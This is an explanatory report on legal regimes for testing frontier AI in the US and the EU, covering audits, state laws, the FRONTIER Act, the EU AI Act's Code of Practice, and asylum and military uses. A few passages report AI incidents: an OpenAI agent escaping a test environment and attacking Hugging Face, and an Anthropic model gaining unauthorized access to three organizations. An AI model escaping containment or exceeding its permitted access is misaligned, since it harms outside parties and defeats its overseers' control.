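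A company can meet the auditing deadline by signing a contract on December 30. The Next Web notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges are also voluntary, and in November Burke found that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, also oversees the DoD office that has to deploy new models quickly.

The audits could still be useful. An auditor inside a company might see models that the company uses internally and never offers to the NSA. Meta and Nvidia were not among the companies that NIST and MeriTalk listed as having CAISI agreements in May, so an auditor there could see work that no federal tester has seen. How much the auditor learns will depend on its contract, which the company negotiates.

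### California and New York

State laws apply whether or not a developer wants to cooperate. The law firm Pillsbury notes that California and New York have passed laws on frontier models.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send to the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

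New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, after amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

These duties depend on how a company trained its model and how much it earns, so they apply whether it sells through an app, an API or a contractor like Palantir. They also cover internal use, which the executive order largely misses. But neither law requires a developer to wait for an outside test before release. A company whose own staff did all the testing can comply with California's disclosure rule by reporting that no outsiders took part.

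### The bills in Congress

Congress could replace some of these state rules. Pillsbury describes a bipartisan draft from June that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override certain state laws. The Congressional Research Service lists two other proposals: the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, which would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment, and a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers transparency, assessment and security testing.

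The most detailed proposal for outside evaluation is the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced in July 2026 with three Democrats and two other Republicans. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) adds duties as developers get larger:

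| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year to check compliance with it |
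| Very large | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether the safety measures are adequate |

An auditor who checks compliance can give a perfect score to a company that follows a weak framework. A licensed verifier, by contrast, would have to judge whether the framework itself was good enough, report at least every six months, and include risks from models the company uses internally. The verifier would send its report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not see the findings first and ask for a gentler draft.

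The company would still choose its verifier. To limit the pressure this puts on verifiers, the Commerce Department would license only organizations that showed they were independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke the licenses of any that lost their independence. GAO would report each year on whether the verifiers were independent and whether there were enough of them.

A developer could release a new model without waiting for the verifier's approval and publish its own report on the model the same day. But if a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. The executive order gives the government no comparable power. For many of its duties, the bill also sets civil penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

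Even if Congress passed the bill soon, very large companies would not have to hire a verifier for more than a year. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies that were already very large would have a year to hire a verifier after the department licensed the first one with capacity to take on work. If the bill became law in January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days, that deadline would fall in mid-2028 or later.

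The bill also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. The definition covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and only if the model helped make certain weapons, acted harmfully without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. It excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so a verifier would have no duty under the bill to assess how DoD uses the same model in a lawful military operation.

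## The EU AI Act and a frontier model sold by API

Under Executive Order 14409, a developer can withhold a new model from the NSA until its public release. The EU AI Act gives developers less choice, because any company that sells a frontier model in Europe must by law evaluate it. But that duty falls on the company itself. Outside testing depends mostly on a code of practice, which the company may decline to sign, and on the European Commission, the EU's executive, which has been able to demand access to a model and test it since August 2026.

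Suppose a US company plans to train a model with 250 billion parameters (weights) on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. It wants to sell the model to European businesses through an API.

### When the model is on the market

A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list APIs as one way to do this. The example company's duties as a seller therefore apply once European customers can send requests to the model, even if the weights never leave a data center in Virginia.

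The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) also treat a model as placed on the market if the company offers it only through its own chatbot or phone app. If the company clearly excluded the EU but a European firm still built the model into a product for the EU, that firm would count as the model's "provider", the company legally responsible for it. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines are not binding but will guide enforcement.

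Internal use is harder to classify. The Commission counts it as placing on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens the company's European job applicants would count, while one that only helps its engineers tidy up code probably would not. However, under one recital, the riskiest models should always be subject to the relevant duties. That seems to include the coding model, although a recital can only help interpret an article and can't create a duty by itself.

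The Act mostly exempts research before release. Its definition of a general-purpose model, as reproduced by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market. A separate article exempts research, testing and development activity before that point.

### The compute threshold

According to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Stricter duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more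 than 10^25 operations.

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. The example model therefore needs about 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the threshold.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, companies should estimate total training compute before the main training run, so the notice could be due months before release.

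The company can argue in its notice that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing power as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users.

### What the Act requires about evaluators

Article 53 applies to all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source models that don't pose systemic risk. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model, give useful information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data.

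Article 55 also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The evaluation must follow standardized protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

The article requires "providers" to perform this evaluation and doesn't mention anyone else. A recital allows them to do it "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Read literally, the Act lets a provider's own staff run every test.

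The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October 2026, describes outside evaluators as a key element of risk assessment and cites Article 55(1)(b). The Commission is reading more into that provision, which only requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It could reasonably argue that a company can't assess some risks well without outside help, but no court appears to have ruled on the question.

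### What the Code of Practice adds

Outside experts drafted the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) as a way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, a signatory must have independent external evaluators test its model, in addition to its own staff, unless one of two exceptions applies.

If the example company signed, its preparations would run roughly as follows:

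| Step | Timing |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission | Within two weeks of learning that training will pass 10^25 operations |
| Confirm a safety framework | Within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before sale |
| Complete the full risk assessment, including outside tests | Before sale |
| Send a report on the model to the Commission's AI Office | Usually by the time of sale |

Evaluators must consider each systemic risk. The Code names four that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. The NSA's threshold in the US covers only large-scale cyberattacks.

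Signatories must give evaluators relevant information and adequate access, computing power and time. Access may include the model's internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 business days (about four weeks) appropriate for most tests, which is close to the longest period of early access under the US order. Signatories may not store or analyze the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without permission, which keeps them from learning the test and training the next model to pass it.

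After release, a separate measure requires signatories to give some outside evaluators free access for continued testing and not to take legal action against those who test in good faith. This could be as useful as the tests before sale for researchers who risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats.

The evaluators can't stop a release. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, after taking their findings into account.

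### Two ways to go without an outsider

A signatory can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the signatory must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference between the two models that would materially increase the risk. The new model must also score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A new frontier model will often fail this test because companies release such models to beat the old scores. The exception better suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model.

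The reference model need not have had an outside evaluation either. It can be any model already on the market when the Code came out in July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A newer model qualifies once it has been through the full risk assessment. The Code doesn't clearly prevent a chain in which each model is only slightly more capable than the last and none has an outside evaluation, though the AI Office could object that the small gains had added up.

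The other exception is for companies that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators they identify. If they still appoint nobody, they can go ahead but must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the model is safe enough. This exception prevents a shortage of experts from blocking releases, but it also gives a company that wants to avoid scrutiny little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms.

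A company that uses either exception must justify it in its report to the AI Office. The public may never see the justification, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### How independent the evaluators are

The Code's list of qualifications covers expertise, information security and confidentiality, but not who pays the evaluator or how much of its income comes from one client. To try to fill this gap, the AI Office showed experts from 19 organizations a proposal in July 2026 for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence, including freedom from the provider's financial and managerial influence. The European Commission describes the results as the office's current views, which may change.

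More than 100 researchers and others proposed stricter terms that September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks AI companies not to use evaluators that they own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or whose payment depends on the findings. Evaluators would also keep full editorial control. The AI Office plans a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access. According to the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the workshop will cover who should grade such evaluators and how long a company may delay publication of their findings.

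Company reports describe outside testing only partially. In 2025, OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofit evaluators, in its report on GPT-5, and Anthropic named Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) checked the outside testing of those two models and six others against the Code's terms. Naming a well-known evaluator is weak evidence that a company met those terms. Apollo, for example, mainly tests whether models deceive their developers, which reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

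### Companies that don't sign

The signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Anthropic and Amazon, according to a copy of the Commission's list kept by AI for Less Suffering. The same list shows that xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the terms on outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025.

Non-signatories have the same duties under the Act and must use other adequate means to show the Commission that they comply. The guidelines suggest that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code and explain the differences, and warn that they may receive more requests for information and access. A non-signatory could still argue that its own staff's tests satisfy Article 55, and the Commission would have to decide whether those tests were good enough. Even for signatories, the Code states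 that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

### When a customer becomes the provider

When a European bank connects the example US company's API to its own software, the company remains the model's provider and stays responsible for the model. The bank may have duties for the system it builds, particularly if that system is high-risk. If the bank thinks the company has broken Articles 53 to 55, it can complain to the European Commission through the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

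A customer can become a provider by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on the customer's own data. The guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training the example model took 3 × 10^25 operations, so the bank would become a provider if it used more than 10^25 operations to fine-tune it.

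Suppose the bank fine-tunes all the model's parameters on a billion tokens of its own documents. That takes 6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × 10^9, or 1.5 × 10^21, operations, which is less than a six-thousandth of the amount that would make the bank the provider. To reach that amount, the bank would have to train on about 6.7 trillion tokens.

If the bank doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power went into the original model, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. It would reach this after training on about 2.2 trillion tokens, still far more than most companies would ever use. A company that became the provider would have to notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

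This rule spares thousands of small businesses the duties of an AI laboratory. But computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is, because a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The Code partly addresses this by requiring the original developer to test how well its safeguards withstand attacks, including fine-tuning. If the developer missed a weakness, a customer could exploit it without having to get the altered model evaluated.

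### Older models and new versions

Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The duties applied to newer models from release, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

Updates can make it unclear which of these dates applies to a model. The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. A provider might therefore argue that a version released in 2026 still counts as an older model because its main training run was in 2024. The Commission might dispute this if the version were much more capable than the original.

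Even when signatories treat a new version as the same model, they must monitor its risks continuously and repeat the full assessment if a change materially undermines their earlier conclusion that the model was safe enough. They can reuse the parts of the earlier assessment that still apply, so a routine update may go to customers without another outside test.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require corrective measures. The WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*,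 2026).

Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, the AI Office must consult the AI Board, made up of representatives of the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate one only if the information it has formally requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, for instance after an alert from its scientific panel.

Once the European Commission has a ground for evaluating a model, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for the model's weights, its source code and at least the level of access that employees have. The Commission can also make the company turn off logging of what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts, but must first consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, or have had contracts with one in at least the past 12 months. The company can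 object to an expert but doesn't choose one. These experts face more specific independence rules than the evaluators whom companies appoint under the Code.

The Commission can also keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

The EU AI Office can evaluate models but is not required to, and it is small. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Until the office grows, it will probably rely heavily on evaluations that companies arrange for themselves.

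### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Not every provider received a request. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some providers. A company that fails to answer or gives misleading information risks a fine.

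In October, Virkkunen said that the office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The requests to these two companies concerned the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and a separate incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the office found the documents insufficient.

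That finding alone does not allow the office to test the models for compliance, because the Act requires it to make a formal request first. If the answers are also inadequate, the office will have its first ground for an evaluation. Euronews described the Commission as investigating both companies, but by early December there appeared to be no public record of a compulsory model evaluation or of formal proceedings that could lead to a fine.

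Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Constantin reports an argument that it does not, because the OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and the research exemption covers testing. The exemption applies only to activity before a model is placed on the market, so the argument is fairly strong for a model that no customer has used but weaker for one already on sale. The Commission can also counter with Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks from the "development" of systemic-risk models as well as from their sale and use. If the exemption argument is right, the AI Office could demand access to the model that the bank uses through the API, but not to a more capable one that the same company is still testing.

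## A European public authority buys an AI system

The EU AI Act classifies models mainly by the computing power used to train them, and the systems built on them by purpose. A bank and a migration authority can therefore use the same assistant under very different rules.

Suppose a migration authority orders a general AI assistant through a cloud contract in early 2028 so staff can draft letters and summarize meetings. By summer, caseworkers are uploading asylum files, at first only to get interview summaries. Then they start to ask the assistant which parts of an applicant's story conflict with earlier statements, and whether the story is believable.

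The example is set in 2028 because the Act's rules on high-risk systems don't apply to asylum work until December 2, 2027. An authority that did all this today would still have to follow data protection and asylum law, but not the Act's high-risk rules.

### How asylum work becomes high-risk

Article 6 of the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III. A separate rule covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The annex lists 25 uses in eight areas, counting critical infrastructure as one use. Four of the uses concern migration: lie detectors, risk assessments of people who want to enter or stay, tools that help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and tools that detect or identify people.

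The list of high-risk uses includes helping to decide who qualifies for asylum, but not drafting a letter about an appointment. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), high-risk asylum systems include those that challenge evidence, highlight inconsistencies or prioritize issues in a case, even if a caseworker makes the final decision. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission took comments on the draft until July 23.

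Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose the provider intended, as shown by its instructions, contracts and sales materials. The company that sells a general assistant may never have mentioned asylum, but under the European Commission's draft guidelines, high-risk uses still count as intended if the company presents the assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude them. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the company's sales examples promote them. If this reading stays in the final guidelines, many companies will probably exclude high-risk uses everywhere they can.

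### Declaring a listed system not high-risk

Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system on the list is not high-risk if the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has already finished, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The exemption never covers profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or behavior.

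The draft guidelines make fine distinctions for asylum work:

| Can be exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|
| Transcribes, translates or neutrally summarizes an interview | Assesses whether the account is credible |
| Shows word-for-word differences between two statements | Labels the differences as credibility concerns |
| Files documents under fixed headings | Ranks documents by how useful they are |
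| Corrects grammar in a finished decision | Adds legal or factual grounds to the decision |

If one assistant did everything in both columns, the European Commission would treat the whole assistant as high-risk, because harmless functions lose the exemption when they are part of a single tool that steers the analysis of eligibility. The authority could keep the exemption for interview summaries by using a separate tool for them.

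The provider makes this declaration itself and needs no one's approval, but it must document its reasons before sale or use and enter the system in an EU database. National authorities can later ask for the reasons, overrule the provider, and fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Digital Omnibus amendments, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), shortened the database entry, so providers no longer have to summarize there why the exemption applies.

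In the example, it is unclear who would make the declaration during the months when caseworkers only ask for neutral summaries. The seller never intended the assistant for asylum files, and the authority becomes the provider only if its new use makes the system high-risk. Neutral summaries don't make it high-risk, so possibly nobody has to write anything down.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

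That changes once the authority uses the assistant to judge credibility. The Act calls an organization that uses a system its "deployer". Under Article 25, a deployer that changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. It also takes on those duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one. The authority would almost certainly be changing the purpose if a manager sent a memo telling everyone to use the assistant this way, but perhaps not if a few caseworkers experimented against instructions.

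The authority hasn't trained a model or written any code, but it now has to manage the system's risks, document how the system works, show that the data used to develop it meets the Act's quality criteria, and design human oversight. It can't do most of this without help from the company that built the assistant.

The Omnibus specifies that the company must give the new provider documentation, information on known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. But the company is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, an exclusion that the draft guidelines encourage. The authority could then have all the duties of a provider without the right to the documents it needs to fulfill them. Article 25 also requires a written agreement on information and access between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, but a company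 that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign one.

An authority in this position should stop using the assistant on asylum claims or buy a product made for that work. That may be a good outcome, since a tool for drafting letters is poorly suited to judging whether someone faces torture at home. But someone at the authority has to notice that the purpose has changed, as was also true at the US benefits agency that ranked claims with a chatbot.

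If the company already sells its assistant for asylum casework, the company is the provider. The authority then has the lighter duties of a deployer, such as following the instructions, assigning trained people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

### Who assesses the system

Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use, it needs a conformity assessment. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including asylum, Article 43 requires the provider to do this itself, through a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. If the authority has become the provider, it certifies the assistant it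 wants to use.

The remaining area is biometrics, which has three listed uses: identifying people remotely, sorting them by sensitive characteristics, and recognizing their emotions. A provider may assess its own system only if it has fully applied harmonized standards, the official European technical standards for meeting the Act, or common specifications that the Commission can issue in their place. Otherwise it must have a notified body assess the system. This is an outside organization that an EU state has designated for the task. It reviews the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and can run its own tests.

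Only three of the 25 uses in Annex III can require an outside assessor, and providers of systems for those three can avoid one once the standards exist. Nearly all the systems that Annex III classes as high-risk can therefore be used on people before any outsider has examined them.

Suppose the authority also wants cameras in its reception centers to identify asylum seekers by comparing their faces with a database. This is remote biometric identification, unlike checking that a traveler matches their own passport photo. A provider that needs an outside assessment can usually choose its notified body. But if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that enforces the Act) acts as the notified body. In these fields, that regulator must be the data protection authority or a body with comparable independence.

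This is the most independent check in the example, because the assessor neither sells nor uses the system, and the provider can't pick a friendlier one. But the same regulator later has to police the system it approved, and may be reluctant to find that it made a mistake.

Under the Omnibus, when one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the EU's AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment and must delegate the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays. If such a company sells a face recognition system for asylum work, the amended text doesn't make clear whether this rule or the one for asylum authorities applies.

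A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If the assistant's developer replaces the underlying model, the provider may have to repeat the internal control procedure, but in asylum work the provider would still assess its own system.

### Impact assessment, registration and urgent use

Article 27 also requires public authorities to assess how a high-risk system from Annex III will affect fundamental rights before they first use it, except in critical infrastructure. The migration authority would describe how and how often caseworkers will use the assistant, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. It would send the results to the market surveillance authority but wouldn't have to wait for a reply.

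The Omnibus lets authorities reuse parts of the data protection assessment that EU law may already require, and requires the AI Office to prepare a questionnaire. This saves work, and completing the questionnaire could make managers think about problems they had missed. But the authority could complete it without testing the assistant on a single asylum file.

Article 49 requires the provider to register the system in the EU database, and a public authority to register its use. The public can read most entries, but those on asylum, migration and law enforcement go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national regulators can see. These entries also omit the summary of the fundamental-rights assessment that other public bodies must provide. A lawyer for asylum seekers therefore can't look up which tools an authority uses. However, the authority must tell applicants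 when a high-risk system helps with decisions about them, so the lawyer would know to ask about it.

Under Article 46, a market surveillance authority can allow a system to be used while its conformity assessment is still under way, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system and request permission during or shortly after its use. If the market surveillance authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. A migration authority is normally not a police or civil protection authority, so it couldn't use this faster route to deal with a sudden rise in applications.

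For an asylum assistant, the exception would bring more outside scrutiny than internal control, the normal route. The regulator can grant the exception only after concluding that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, while under internal control nobody outside the provider has to reach that conclusion.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Union postponed most of them a week before that date because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The current dates are:

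| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| December 2, 2027 | Rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| August 2, 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |
| December 31, 2030 | Deadline for older AI components of the EU's large migration and police databases |

The Omnibus postponed the rules on classification, technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The articles on conformity assessment and registration seem to have kept their 2026 date, but this should make little practical difference because no Annex III system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

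A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. One lawful sale before the rules start also exempts later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. An authority that buys an asylum tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for 32 months after the rules start without the tool meeting them. This gives sellers and buyers a reason to complete sales before the rules start.

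The assistant in the example probably wouldn't qualify for the exemption, because the authority first used it on asylum claims in 2028 and there was no earlier high-risk system to exempt. Even an older asylum tool could lose its exemption if it runs in the cloud and its developer keeps replacing the model, since a new model may well count as a significant change in design.

### The argument over self-assessment

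The Act gives a practical reason for relying on providers. According to one recital, professional certifiers have experience with product safety, but Annex III raises different kinds of risk, so outside assessment should stay limited at least at first. A certifier who knows how to test a pacemaker may not know how to judge a tool that assesses asylum claims. If all 25 uses needed a notified body in December 2027, providers could wait months for one of the few qualified assessors, and authorities might keep using worse tools in the meantime.

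Cost is a weaker argument, at least on the Commission's figures. When it proposed the Act in 2021, the Commission estimated that verifying a typical high-risk system, priced at about €170,000, would cost €3,000 to €7,500, or less than 5% of the price. However, the estimate predates today's large language models, which are harder to assess.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act already overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the Omnibus gained time without fixing either problem. On this view, requiring an outside assessor would only add to the burden.

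The main objection to self-assessment is that the provider wants the system to pass. In the asylum example, the authority may be both provider and user, and it has a backlog of claims that the assistant would help clear. The people who bear the risk can't choose a different authority. The draft guidelines warn that errors in this field can cause severe and sometimes irreversible harm, including removal from the country.

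The lack of standards is a weak reason to let providers assess their own asylum systems. When no standard exists for a biometric system, the Act requires an outside assessment, but it lets the provider of an asylum system decide what level of accuracy is sufficient. The shortage of notified bodies is also a less persuasive reason here, because the Act already makes the market surveillance authority the assessor when asylum authorities need an outside assessment of biometric tools. That authority could also assess tools that evaluate credibility, if it had enough staff.

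Regulators can still inspect a system once it is in use, and a provider that expects an inspection has a reason to be careful. But by the time of an inspection, the authority may have refused hundreds of people partly on the assistant's advice. Each EU state also decides to what extent it will fine its own public bodies.

The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas without a new law, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change. The Commission must consider how well internal control has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies. Evidence of how well internal control has worked is very unlikely to exist before 2028.

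### What procurement law adds

A buyer that wants an outside test can ask for one in its contract. Directive 2014/24/EU sets the general rules for public purchases above certain values, and its provisions on testing are mostly optional.

Every tender under the directive needs technical specifications, which describe what the buyer wants. They can refer to standards or set levels of performance, such as a maximum error rate for translations from Dari, but must not favor one company's product without good reason. The buyer may also require a test report or certificate from an accredited outside body. It must accept equivalent certificates, and other proof from a bidder that could not get one in time through no fault of its own. Requiring a test report would have helped little in the example, because the authority was buying a tool for letters and would have asked for tests on letters.

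The directive also offers several ways to buy:

- **Negotiated purchase without a notice.** The authority can approach a company directly in a few cases, for example if only one supplier can technically do the work, or in an extreme emergency that the authority could neither foresee nor cause.
- **Innovation partnership.** The authority pays a company to develop something that isn't on the market, in stages, and can then buy the result without a new competition if it meets the agreed performance and cost. The authority judges whether it does, much as DoD does with its prototypes. A general assistant would not qualify, but a new asylum tool might.
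- **Framework agreement.** The authority fixes the terms for up to four years in most cases and then places orders. An order can't substantially change those terms, so if a cloud framework gives buyers no right to test, it may be too late to add one when ordering the assistant.

These routes are optional, and choosing one neither removes an authority's duties under the AI Act nor triggers an independent test. The later switch from letters to asylum files may not involve procurement law, because the authority can start uploading files without buying anything.

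A Commission-supported group of procurement specialists has published model contractual clauses for AI, most recently updated in March 2025. There is one version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for other systems. The high-risk version commits the supplier to many of the Act's requirements, including those on data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and provides for audits. The clauses are voluntary and must be attached to a full contract that covers matters such as payment and liability.

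The authority would probably have chosen the lighter version for its letter-drafting assistant, or accepted the seller's standard terms. It could have added a clause requiring the seller to provide documents and test access if the authority later wanted to use the assistant for a purpose listed in Annex III. A large cloud company might refuse this clause to a single small buyer but accept it in a framework agreement covering a whole government.

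These procurement rules may soon change. On September 9, 2026, the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the 2014 directive and two related ones, and would apply directly in every EU state, according to Jones Day's *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. The law firm's summary emphasizes easier bidding across borders and less paperwork. EU leaders aim to finish negotiations in the last quarter of 2027, according to *Public Procurement Act* (2026), a note from ANCE, an Italian construction association. The 2014 directive applies until a new law takes effect.

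Europalov's *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser* (2026) gives the proposal's full title, which names more than a dozen other EU laws that the proposal would amend. The list includes the EU's law on the cybersecurity of digital products but not the AI Act, so providers of asylum tools would continue to assess themselves.

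## European defense purchases outside the AI Act

An asylum tool's purpose determines which rules it must meet under the EU AI Act. Purpose also determines whether the Act applies to a system at all, and most military uses of AI fall outside it. This exclusion affects general-purpose models too, because European armed forces have begun to buy them.

On December 16, 2025, France's armed forces ministry awarded the Paris developer Mistral AI a three-year framework agreement, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the armed forces, the ministry's departments and affiliated bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission can use Mistral's models, software and services. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, runs the agreement.

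Thierry (2026) reports in *Un véritable changement de paradigme* that the partnership covers drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and controlling a robotic unit called Pendragon. These uses are broader than Army Recognition's inference that staff would mostly summarize reports, translate manuals and search maintenance records.

### What the exclusion covers

Article 2(3) exempts AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, regardless of who sells or uses them. The exemption covers a private company that uses AI to analyze satellite images for an army, just as it covers the army itself. But it doesn't cover everything a defense ministry does. If a ministry used AI to screen applicants for jobs in its canteens, the purpose would arguably be ordinary employment, and the high-risk rules could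 apply.

Recital 24 covers products with both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company sells a document-analysis tool to insurers and to armies. The company must comply with the Act because some of the intended uses are civilian, but an army can use the tool on captured documents without taking on any duties under the Act. The end of the recital, reproduced by DATUREX, also excludes the army's use if the company intended the tool only for civilians. The army may benefit a little from the company's compliance work, but if the company assessed the tool for insurance claims, the army still doesn't know how well it reads captured documents.

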